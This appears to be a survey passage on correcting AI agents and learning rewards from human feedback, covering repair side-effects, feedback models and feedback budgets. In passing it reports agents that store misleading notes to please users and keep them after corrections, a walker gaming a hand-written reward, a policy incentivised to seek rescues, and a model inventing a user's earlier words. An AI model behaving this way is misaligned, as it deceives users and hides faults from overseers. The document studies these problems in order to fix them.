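Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a tool for correcting teams of language-model agents. Users can reset the team to an earlier message, edit it, and let the agents continue. In one test, five agents had to find how many times a baseball player had batted in 1977. They exchanged 71 messages and gave the wrong answer. Eight participants, all experienced with language models, each had 30 minutes to get a team to the right answer on this task or a similar one. Although they started with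 a list of the agents' errors, only two succeeded.

This result is much worse than the Mario study's, even though these participants knew more about the technology. The Mario users chose from ten actions and saw the effect within seconds. Epperson and colleagues' participants sometimes asked a web-browsing agent for several steps at once when it could do only one, which they could not have known without understanding how it worked. They also struggled to tell whether an edit had made a difference, because language models can respond differently each time. Both successful participants had edited early messages. A more basic limit is that rewinding cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

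Users also have trouble making corrections last. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections that people had given to coding agents, such as to clean up temporary files, and tested whether agents followed them on later tasks. Averaged over six models, agents satisfied 31.6 per cent of these preferences with no record of them, 42.5 per cent with a widely used memory system, and 55.0 per cent when shown every rule directly. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it.

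Zhou and colleagues therefore turn each correction into a rule that states where it applies and what its exceptions are, and they add a check on the agent's work where a reliable one is possible. Such rules, written in advance, brought compliance to 70.1 per cent. In a separate test with simulated users, the complete system learned its own rules and had the fewest violations in all six combinations of model and benchmark, though one model still broke 69 per cent of the preferences on one benchmark.

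The effect of a correction also depends on whether it changes the agent's memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that, to please a user, had stored something misleading. Telling one agent that it had been wrong reduced its later failure rate only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent. Editing its memory reduced the rate to 30.3 per cent, about the level expected if it had stored nothing. A user who hears the agent accept a correction cannot tell that the old note is still there.

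### When a repair breaks something else

A repair can do harm even when it fixes the fault the user saw. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail without it, $\rho$ the share of those failures that it fixes, and $\beta$ the share of successes that it breaks. Kwon and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

$$\Delta = p\,\rho - (1-p)\,\beta$$

One correction, applied to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, fixed 5 of 9 failures but broke 8 of 41 successes, so the robot ended up with three fewer successes. Good agents need more careful repairs. If an agent fails once in a hundred attempts, even a correction that fixes every failure does harm overall if it breaks more than one of the 99 successes.

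In the Mario system, two patches can conflict when they apply to the same situation. Suppose one patch makes Mario jump whenever an enemy is close, and another makes him stand still at the edge of a cliff. Both apply when he meets an enemy at the edge of a cliff. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with contradictory goals can create new unwanted behaviour, and suggest letting users choose whether a patch applies everywhere or only in one place.

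Patches to a language-model agent's written instructions have similar effects. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes adding them one at a time. One patch fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46. Most of the broken tasks were unrelated to the fault the patch was meant to fix.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, found that a patch that helps on its own can do harm when combined with others. They therefore add each new patch to those already accepted, rerun stored tasks, and keep the patch only if neither the overall score nor the correctness of the work falls by more than a small tolerance. Someone correcting a household robot has no such tasks to rerun, so the manufacturer would have to provide them.

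The choice of test tasks matters because a general test can miss damage to behaviour close to the repaired fault. *PatchBench* (2026) examined repairs that alter a language model's internal activity. After one such repair, a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.07 points, but its score for preserving acceptable behaviour close to the fault fell by 26.3 points.

Carrying a repair over to a new task can also go wrong. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, gave agents the record of an earlier task, either after a failure or after a user-approved repair. On a set of office workflows, agents completed 23 of 100 new tasks with the failed record, 67 with the repaired one and 42 with no record. On a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, repairing the record made no overall difference. In one of these tasks, the user had earlier approved one way of discounting future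 payments, but the new request specified another. The agent calculated both answers and submitted the one that used the previously approved method.

Agents can overgeneralise even when nobody has corrected them. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), models wrote notes after ordinary interactions and used them later. With notes that emphasised rigour, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed there were flaws in 64.5 per cent of sound arguments, whereas no model did so in more than 4 per cent without notes.

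Users may therefore want to take a correction back. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated robots that learned from three people in turn, and tried to produce the robot that would have existed if one of those people had never taken part. This worked when people corrected the robot by taking over the controls, if the system had kept a log and repeated the other people's training sessions in their original order. Deleting one person's data and retraining on everything else at once did not work as well, because it lost the order.

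When people only nudged the robot, no method recovered the intended result. If a nudge moves the robot 30 per cent of the way towards what a person wants, the recorded correction is still 70 per cent the robot's own action, which the removed person had helped to shape. The people in these simulations were scripted programs, but anyone who designs a robot for a shared home has to choose between takeovers and nudges.

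## What does each kind of feedback tell an agent?

A parent who wants the cup robot to keep away from a child could take over, nudge the robot, demonstrate a better route, press the stop button or say what is wrong. Each correction is evidence about the reward function the parent has in mind, which the robot cannot observe. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the parent could have done and how often the parent makes mistakes.

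### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice among options, each corresponding to some behaviour by the robot. For example, a person can press the stop button or leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to the robot staying where it is, and leaving it alone corresponds to the robot completing its current trajectory. Pressing the button is therefore evidence that staying put has the higher return.

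People sometimes pick the worse option, so Jeon and colleagues use a *noisily rational* model, in which better options are more likely but never certain. If option $c$ leads to a return of $R(c)$, the probability that the person chooses it is

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best. For a preference query, which has two options, the formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

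$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a user picks the better behaviour 73 per cent of the time when its return is one unit higher, and 95 per cent of the time when its return is three units higher.

Suppose the cup robot has two hypotheses about the parent. If the parent cares mainly about speed, the direct route is better by one unit. If the parent cares mainly about the child, the detour is better by one unit. The robot starts at even odds, shows both routes, and the parent picks the detour. That answer has a probability of 0.73 under the second hypothesis and 0.27 under the first, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the second by $0.73/0.27$, or about 2.7. After $n$ answers that all favour the detour, the probability that the parent cares mainly about the child is

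$$P_n = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta n}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is 73 per cent after one answer, 88 after two and 95 after three. An opposite answer would cancel one of them. The calculation assumes that the parent's mistakes are independent, so it doesn't cover a parent who misjudges the routes the same way each time.

Suppose the parent is distracted and their $\beta$ is 0.2, but the robot still assumes it is 1. The parent picks the better route only 55 per cent of the time. Three agreeing answers should raise the probability to 65 per cent, but the robot raises it to 95 per cent. It would take 15 agreeing answers to justify that confidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, in simulations and a user study, that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage the learned reward. Fitting $\beta$ to data from real people helped, even when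 their mistakes were systematic.

### Seven kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What the user must know | What the agent can infer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | How to do the whole task | The demonstrated route is better than others the user could have taken | Neglecting something that matters |
| Correction of a movement or action | A better action at that moment | The corrected behaviour is better than the original | Changing one thing by accident while fixing another |
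| Takeover | How to recover from the current state | The robot was doing badly, and the recovery was an improvement | Stepping in late, or recovering clumsily |
| Rating | How good the behaviour was on some scale | Roughly where it ranks among other behaviours | Changing standards |
| Preference query | Which of two behaviours is better | Which has the higher return | Near-random answers when the two are similar |
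| Stop signal | That the robot should not continue | Stopping was better than continuing | Stopping late, or stopping harmless behaviour |
| Language | How to put the wish into words | Which behaviours fit the words | Leaving out what seems obvious |

A demonstration can reveal a lot because the user could have shown any other trajectory instead. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a rug and a goal. A user's choice between two routes that both reach the goal can show that the robot should avoid the rug, but nothing about the goal. A single demonstration provides evidence about both.

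However, people who demonstrate a task rarely attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

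where $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the user cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. The last two appear only as a product. A user who doesn't care about the laptop therefore produces the same demonstrations as one who cares but wasn't paying attention. Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks about them.

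When a user pushes a robot's arm, the robot has to infer how the rest of its movement should change. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that smoothly bends the whole planned path towards the new position while keeping its start and end fixed. The robot then compares this path with those that other pushes would have produced. If the user lifts the arm clear of a laptop and accidentally tilts the cup it is holding, the robot may treat the tilt as intentional.

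Takeovers show when a person stepped in and what they did next. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. People stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed for a while. The robot's latest action was about equally good, relative to the best available, whether or not the person took over, contrary to the assumption in some earlier methods that people step in when the robot picks a bad action. Penalising the last action before a takeover may therefore penalise the wrong one. The takeovers were also further from optimal than human demonstrations, and sometimes followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

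Ratings give more information than comparisons about how good a behaviour is, but the steps on the scale may not be equal. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each rating covers some range of returns, and its algorithm learns where the boundaries lie. A step from 1 to 2 can therefore reflect a bigger difference in return than a step from 4 to 5. The boundaries can also move over time. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish robots relative to what they expect, so someone might praise a delivery in the first week and complain about an equally good one in the tenth.

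A stop signal reveals little about what the robot should have done instead. Baur and colleagues model the chance of a stop at step $\tau$ as

$$h_\tau = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t \le \tau} \rho^{\tau - t}\,\Delta_t\Big)$$

where $\Delta_t$ is how much worse the action at step $t$ was than the best one, $\lambda$ is how strict the user is, and $\rho$ controls how quickly they forget earlier mistakes. Their simulated users had $\rho = 0.1$, so a mistake one step earlier counted for only a tenth as much as a current one. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants responded to longer trends, which suggests that real users may need a higher value. The choice to stop the robot can be informative too. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who hits the stop button has chosen not to correct the robot or talk to it.

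Users can express in words a wish that would take many demonstrations to convey, but a literal reading can defeat the purpose. For example, a robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". Jeon and colleagues' model avoids this reading by comparing the instruction with others the user could have given, since someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so. Users also leave out requirements that seem obvious. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a software agent that is asked to fix a bug and does not realise that the fix must remain compatible with older versions.

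### Who works out which actions lead to success?

Demonstrations, corrections and takeovers all require the user to know what to do. Someone who corrects a robot loading a dishwasher has to know which placement will crack a glass when the door closes. A user who rates or compares finished loads only has to notice the crack. Because the agent works out the cause itself, it can become better at the task than the user.

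The disadvantage of comparisons is that the agent has to produce something worth judging. When success takes a long run of correct moves, a user comparing an untrained agent's attempts would see repeated failures, whereas a single demonstration would show a complete solution. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine adjustments. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even with the same $\beta$ for both.

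### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Even perfect demonstrations leave the reward uncertain. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem the paper called *degeneracy*. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every behaviour is optimal. More plausible explanations can also be hard to tell apart. Someone who carries cups from the sofa to the dishwasher may want clean cups, a clear table or some exercise.

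If the person acts optimally, new situations can help tell these explanations apart. If the dishwasher were beside the sofa, someone who wanted exercise would take a longer route. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied this for entropy-regularised problems, where the person benefits from varying their actions and so is noisily rational. They showed how to resolve the ambiguity by observing the person pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

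This no longer works if nobody knows how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. At least three explanations fit any policy perfectly:

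- the person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and does it;
- the person wants nothing, and would act this way whatever the reward;
- the person hates everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

Further observation cannot rule any of these out, because all three predict the same actions in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. The three explanations are simpler than any realistic account of human wants and biases. Any realistic account also has a counterpart of about the same complexity that reverses both the reward and the planner. A robot that chose the reversed account would pursue the opposite of what the person wants. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But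 the three explanations are so short that only a contrived language would make them complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add assumptions that observation cannot supply. One such assumption is the noisily rational model, which rules out a person who always picks the worst action. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that when people are irrational, this model can lead to such poor inferences that a robot would do better to keep its initial beliefs. But it also found that, in three domains, a robot that models the irrationality correctly can learn more about the reward from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour, because irrational behaviour varied more with the reward.

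Other kinds of feedback also require assumptions. An answer to a preference query is itself behaviour, and a robot with no assumptions could take it to mean the opposite. But some assumptions are easier to defend than others. It is more plausible that people usually pick the result they prefer when comparing two short videos than that they act optimally throughout a twenty-minute task. Using several kinds of feedback also means that what the robot learns need not depend entirely on one assumption.

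### Combining several kinds

If the mistakes in different pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed, a robot can multiply their probabilities, as it did with the parent's three answers. Each kind of feedback has its own $\beta$ or similar parameter, which determines how much weight it gets. With comparisons alone, doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so a mistake in $\beta$ may only change the scale. When the robot also learns from demonstrations, a wrong $\beta$ does more harm because it also changes which source the robot favors when they disagree.

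Baur and colleagues' method learns a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. In a small grid, each kind of feedback left different gaps when used alone. Demonstrations determined the reward along the demonstrated path but left it uncertain across much of the grid. Ratings identified the goal and little else, while stops marked the areas to avoid.

To test whether combining kinds of feedback helps, the researchers gave each combination 64 pieces of feedback in total, or 256 for the lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft. They searched for the best way to divide that total among the kinds. In the table, random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

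| Task | Best single kind | Demonstrations and ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 55.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 100.0 (any) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
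| Lunar lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 | 112.4 |

Using all four kinds of feedback never clearly beat using the best single kind, and it did much worse in two of the grids, where 64 pieces of feedback were probably too few to divide four ways. Demonstrations and ratings together did better, averaging about 91 across the six tasks, compared with 79 for all four kinds and 78 for demonstrations alone. However, that pair was singled out only after the results for all six possible pairs were known, and it did badly in the grid with a trap. The budget also counted a demonstration and a rating as one piece of feedback each, although a demonstration would usually take a person longer to give.

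Combining all four kinds of feedback looks better when each kind has its own allocation. With 385 pieces of feedback in total, the combination scored 100, 100 and 95 in the three grids. It also offered some protection against users who were noisier than the model assumed. When Baur and colleagues made the comparisons almost random without adjusting the model, a reward learned from comparisons alone kept 79 per cent of its score in the cliff grid and 25 per cent in the sparse grid. A reward learned from all four kinds kept 90 per cent in both.

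Noisy demonstrations were the exception, cutting the combined score to 38 per cent of its original level in the cliff grid and 50 per cent in the sparse one. A likely reason is that the model treats every step of a demonstration as a separate, nearly optimal choice, so it takes one careless demonstration as many pieces of strong evidence about the reward. A single demonstration in which a user carries the coffee past the laptop without thinking could therefore outweigh several correct answers about keeping away from it.

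All the feedback in these experiments came from programs, which can make some kinds look more useful than they would be in practice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments and found that descriptions generally worked best. But each description gave the true average reward for a group of similar situations, which few people could state. Demonstrations worked best in one environment, where the agent controlled a swimming robot, so the ranking also depended on the task.

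### Learning a reward or changing the policy

A robot can use a person's correction to learn what they want or to change its policy directly. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, took the first approach with 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm. They turned each correction into two sets of comparisons. The first is based on the assumption that the person preferred the corrected movement to the planned one, and the second on the assumption that the person liked the robot's behaviour less and less as the intervention approached.

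The first set was particularly good for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, and the second for predicting when they would step in, with an average error of about a second. A combination of the two did well at both, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. But every movement in the test ended in a correction, so the results do not show how often the method would predict a correction when none was coming. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

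Changing the policy directly skips this step. The simplest method adds the person's actions to the training data and imitates them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a faster method, which leaves the original policy fixed, learns a small adjustment to its actions, and updates that adjustment after every episode with a takeover. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) treats a correction as a sign that the person prefers their action to the one the robot had planned, as Wang and Fitzgerald do, but trains the policy on these preferences. All of these methods need the person's actions to be good, or at least better than the robot's. *ROVE* (2026) argues that this isn't safe to assume for humanoid robots, which are so hard to control remotely that takeovers vary in quality.

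Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, uses takeovers mainly to suggest what the robot should try. The robot already has a reward for completing the task, and each action a person takes during a takeover adds a small bonus. In ordinary reinforcement learning, part of that bonus would spread to the steps before the takeover, and the robot would learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of future return. The robot chooses actions using the estimate that includes the bonus, but the value of later steps comes from the one that leaves it out. When the researchers merged the two estimates, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse.

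Four people then trained simulated robots on two tasks using six methods. Q-OIL did best and needed fewer interventions. Pure imitation learned something useful but copied the mistakes, and a method that penalised the behaviour before each takeover failed to learn in the time available. The researchers also compared Q-OIL with and without the bonus on a real two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of 30 attempts with the bonus and in none without it. It succeeded at pouring coffee beans in 70 per cent of attempts with the bonus and 30 per cent without it, but with only ten attempts each, that gap could easily be due to chance.

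Q-OIL's advantage depends on already having a correct reward. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less and the robot goes back to maximising the task reward. That is useful if the person was only helping it grip a bottle. But if a parent took over to steer the robot away from a child, and the task reward depends only on cups, the robot may stop keeping its distance once the parent stops intervening. For the behaviour to last, the robot would have to learn from the takeover that distance from the child is part of the reward.

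## How much feedback does it take?

A parent who takes over once to steer the robot away from a child gives it one piece of evidence about the reward. More corrections would bring its behaviour closer to what the parent wants, but each takes time, and reinforcement learning can need millions of steps of practice. The *feedback budget* is the number of answers, demonstrations or hours that users can give.

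A learned reward function lets people train an agent without judging everything it does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an agent practised the driving game Enduro for 4 million frames and learned to keep level with other cars. Contractors in the same project took three to five seconds on average to compare two short clips. At four seconds a frame, commenting on every frame would have taken 185 days nonstop. The researchers instead made about 1,300 comparisons, and the reward model supplied the rewards for everything else.

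They also estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the feedback further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion makes sense for a company that hires people to train one agent, but the owner of a household robot is unlikely to spend five hours on every chore. Leike and colleagues add that keeping costs down matters commercially, because developers will be tempted to build unaligned agents if aligned ones are more expensive or perform worse.

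### A correct reward exists, but learning it may be unaffordable

Leike and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever aligned behaviour is possible, but their argument gives no way to find out which histories are acceptable. A robot that makes 20 moves with four options each, as in an earlier example, can act in about 1.1 trillion ways. If any collection of these could be the acceptable one, judging one sequence gives no information about the others, and the user has to judge them all. At four seconds each, that would take about 140,000 years. Leike and colleagues note that with unlimited data from the right situations, even a lookup table could represent the correct reward. With a realistic amount of feedback, the reward model has to generalise from the cases the user has judged to the rest.

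They think this could become easier or harder. An agent that has learned to do a wide range of real tasks may already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, so the user would only have to connect the reward to them. But an agent whose inductive biases differ from a person's may solve tasks in surprising ways, and may then need better biases as well as more labels.

### Counting the answers

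Suppose a robot has narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 reward functions, all equally likely. A perfect answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question eliminates half of those that remain. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, about ten such answers are enough to identify the right one. The robot needs $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 9.97$ bits of information, and each such answer provides one bit.

Real answers are sometimes wrong. If each is right with probability $p$, and the mistakes are independent, one answer carries at most

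$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 73 per cent accuracy, as in the earlier example of the Bradley–Terry model, an answer carries at most 0.16 bits, so the robot needs about 62 answers. The distracted parent, who was right only 55 per cent of the time, provides about 0.007 bits per answer and would have to give about 1,400. Poorly chosen questions would raise all these numbers.

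The number of answers needed rises slowly with the number of candidate rewards. A million candidates take only twice as many answers as a thousand. If the reward depends on 20 features, and each can have one of ten weights, there are $10^{20}$ candidates, but 67 perfect answers could in principle identify the right one, or about 415 answers at 73 per cent accuracy. This is far fewer than a trillion separate verdicts because we have assumed that 20 known features are enough. If the parent cares about something else, no number of answers will lead the robot to the right reward.

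### Why predicting the user's choices is not enough

Developers can test a reward model by checking how often it correctly predicts comparisons it was not trained on. A high score does not guarantee that an agent trained with the model will behave well.

If 1 per cent of the clips shown to a parent include the robot brushing past a child, about 2 per cent of randomly chosen pairs contain such a clip. A reward model that is wrong about these clips and right about everything else will predict at least 98 per cent of a careful parent's choices. But if it scores brushing past the child above every other behaviour, a well-trained robot will do it on every trip.

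The general problem is that training changes how often each behaviour occurs. Let $e(\tau)$ be the size of the reward model's error on trajectory $\tau$, let $\mu(\tau)$ be how often that trajectory appears in the feedback data, and let $\nu(\tau)$ be how often the trained agent produces it. Then

$$\text{average error for the trained agent} \;\le\; \max_\tau \frac{\nu(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)} \times \text{average error in the data}$$

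In the example, the ratio is 100, because the agent now always behaves in a way found in only 1 per cent of the data. An average error of 0.01 in the data can therefore become an error of 1. If the data contain no examples of the new behaviour, the ratio is infinite and the test gives no assurance.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is an inefficient way to find such an error. If only one clip in 10,000 shows the robot brushing past the child, the parent would have to make about 15,000 random comparisons for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such clip. Leike and colleagues therefore want reward models to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, both to steer it away from bad ones and to encourage it to try good ones. They knew of no principled way to achieve this.

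### How quickly the error shrinks

Some researchers have proved how an agent's performance improves with the number of comparisons. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, consider an agent that learns from a stored collection of trajectories and can ask about pairs of them. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N(1-\gamma)^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d}{K(1-\gamma)}}$$

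Here $N$ is the amount of stored data, $K$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $C$ is larger when the stored data cover the relevant behaviour poorly, $d$ measures how complex the possible rewards are, and $\kappa$ depends on how answers vary with the difference in return. More comparisons shrink only the second term. Halving that term takes about four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many.

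A user who values their time should therefore stop before the behaviour is perfect. Suppose that misaligned behaviour costs the user $c/\sqrt{K}$ minutes in total and each answer takes $a$ minutes. The sum $c/\sqrt{K} + aK$ is smallest at

$$K = \left(\frac{c}{2a}\right)^{2/3}$$

With $c = 1{,}000$ minutes and four seconds per answer, this comes to about 383 answers. The user spends 26 minutes answering and still loses 51 minutes to the robot's remaining faults. This calculation suits a robot that leaves cups behind, but not one that might injure a child, because the parent would not weigh that risk against a few minutes of answering questions.

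Without stored data, the guarantees can be much weaker. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, study an agent that makes two complete attempts in each round and learns only which one the user prefers. The answer doesn't reveal how much better that attempt was or which step made the difference. They prove that the agent's average shortfall still approaches zero as the rounds continue, provided that the rewards and transitions are smooth in a precise sense. Ignoring logarithms, it shrinks at least as fast as

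$$K^{-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}}, \qquad \beta = 1 + \frac{2\nu}{d}$$

where $\nu$ measures smoothness and $d$ is now the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and an action. When $\nu = d$, the formula gives $\beta = 3$, and halving the guaranteed shortfall takes 64 times as many comparisons. If the number of dimensions doubles while the smoothness stays the same, $\beta$ falls to 2, and the factor rises to 4,096. Real agents may learn much faster than this worst-case guarantee. But a proof that an agent eventually learns from comparisons can still leave the cost far beyond what any user could pay.

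### What experiments have needed

Experiments have needed anywhere from ten comparisons to 10,000. The table lists results from Christiano and colleagues (2017), *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) and *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Each agent started without example behaviour and learned its task from preference queries alone. A "program" is a simulated teacher that knows the true reward and always prefers the clip that earns more.

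| Year | Task | Queries | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | People, mostly contractors | Close to training on the true reward |
| 2017 | Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Substantial learning in most games |
| 2017 | One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| 2021 | Walking or running with three simulated bodies | 1,400 each | A program | Matched training on the true reward |
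| 2021 | One-legged robot doing a backflip | 50 | The researchers | Learned the backflip |
| 2026 | Robot arm closing a door | 500 | A program | 97.8% success, averaged over training |
| 2026 | Robot arm using a hammer | 10,000 | A program | 29.9% success, averaged over training |

The number of queries used to teach a backflip fell from 900 to 50. This is the most direct sign of progress, although in both cases the researchers answered the queries themselves and knew how their systems worked. Lee and colleagues also used human feedback to repair a flawed reward. A simulated walker had earned the maximum score under a hand-written reward by walking on one leg, and they trained it to walk on both with 200 human answers. None of their experiments with people took more than an hour of human time.

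Learning from people takes somewhat more feedback than experiments with simulated teachers suggest. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. In the Atari games, a set of human answers often worked about as well as a set of simulated answers 40 per cent smaller. The researchers allowed for one human answer in ten being random, which would make 5 per cent of answers wrong. By the earlier formula, that error rate alone would raise the number of answers needed by about 40 per cent, which is in line with these results.

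People can also do better than the program. In Enduro, the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and their agent beat one trained with the same learning method on the game's own score. But in Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

Yang and colleagues used the fewest queries, ten per task, on benchmarks of robot arms and mazes. Their agent could already draw on a stored collection of trajectories. It averaged 65.3 on a normalised scale across ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 30.4 for an earlier method with the same ten queries, but scored only 27.5 and 21.5 in the two largest mazes.

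Some of the success with ten queries had little to do with the answers. Yang and colleagues also trained agents on the same stored data with a reward of zero at every step. On a task that involved pushing an object, agents scored 57.5 with the zero reward and 59.1 with the reward learned from ten queries. On the hammer task, they scored 46.1 with random rewards and 50.3 with the learned reward. The answers mattered much more on other tasks, such as sweeping, where they raised the score from 29.0 to 78.5. A low query count is therefore informative only if we also know how well the same agent would do without any answers.

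### Where the savings come from

Comparisons teach little until the agent does something worth judging, so Lee and colleagues let it explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase it earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$th most similar state in its memory. This requires no human effort, and the first clips shown to the user are more varied and coherent. Adding this phase to the 2017 method also improved its results on two of three walking and running tasks.

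Lee and colleagues' other saving comes from reusing old experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from recent behaviour, because the reward model keeps changing and earlier rewards go out of date. Lee and colleagues kept all past experience and recalculated its rewards whenever the reward model changed. Suppose the cup robot passed a child a hundred times before the parent objected. After the reward model learns from the objection, the system lowers the reward for all hundred passes, and the robot can learn from them without repeating any. On a four-legged walking task, recalculating the rewards improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further.

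A *world model*, which predicts the results of actions, can also reduce the amount of practice an agent needs. Leike and colleagues point out that when the reward model changes, an agent with a world model can make a new plan without trying it in the environment. Nabail and colleagues' agent simulates sequences of 7 or 11 actions, scores them with its learned reward, and adds a bonus where its predictions are uncertain. Across ten robot-arm tasks, it averaged 76.1 per cent success during training, compared with about 61 per cent for two methods that had the same amounts of feedback but no world model.

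That gain came mainly from using the world model to seek out informative behaviour. A version with the world model but without the uncertainty bonuses or the new way of choosing queries averaged only 62.6 per cent. On a running task with camera images, the methods without a world model did better than both versions that had one.

Other people's answers can also reduce how much feedback a new user has to give. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied language assistants that may ask five questions before responding. Each task had about 15 relevant preferences, such as the level of detail or the tone, and a typical user cared about two to four. Their system first uses complete profiles of other users to learn which preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples, so one answer helps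 predict another.

After five questions, the system's responses matched 80.8 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 68.5 per cent for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the advantage came from the correlations between preferences. The system is likely to save the fewest questions for a user with an unusual combination of preferences, because it starts by assuming the common ones.

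These users were also simulated. When the researchers made them more talkative, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated user accepted these inventions, whereas a real user might well have objected.

People have also produced a great deal of material that could serve as feedback if someone labelled it. Leike and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the films in a large online database totalled about 500,000 hours. Labelling them all would cost about $50 million if it took ten times as long as watching them and labellers were paid $10 an hour. That is too much for one user, but a large company could afford it and spread the cost over everyone who uses its agents.

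### When to collect the feedback

The same number of answers can produce very different behaviour depending on when users give them. Christiano and colleagues compared feedback spread over the whole of training with feedback collected only at the start. The early answers were about the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent, and the resulting reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Ibarz and colleagues later found the same weakness in frozen reward models.

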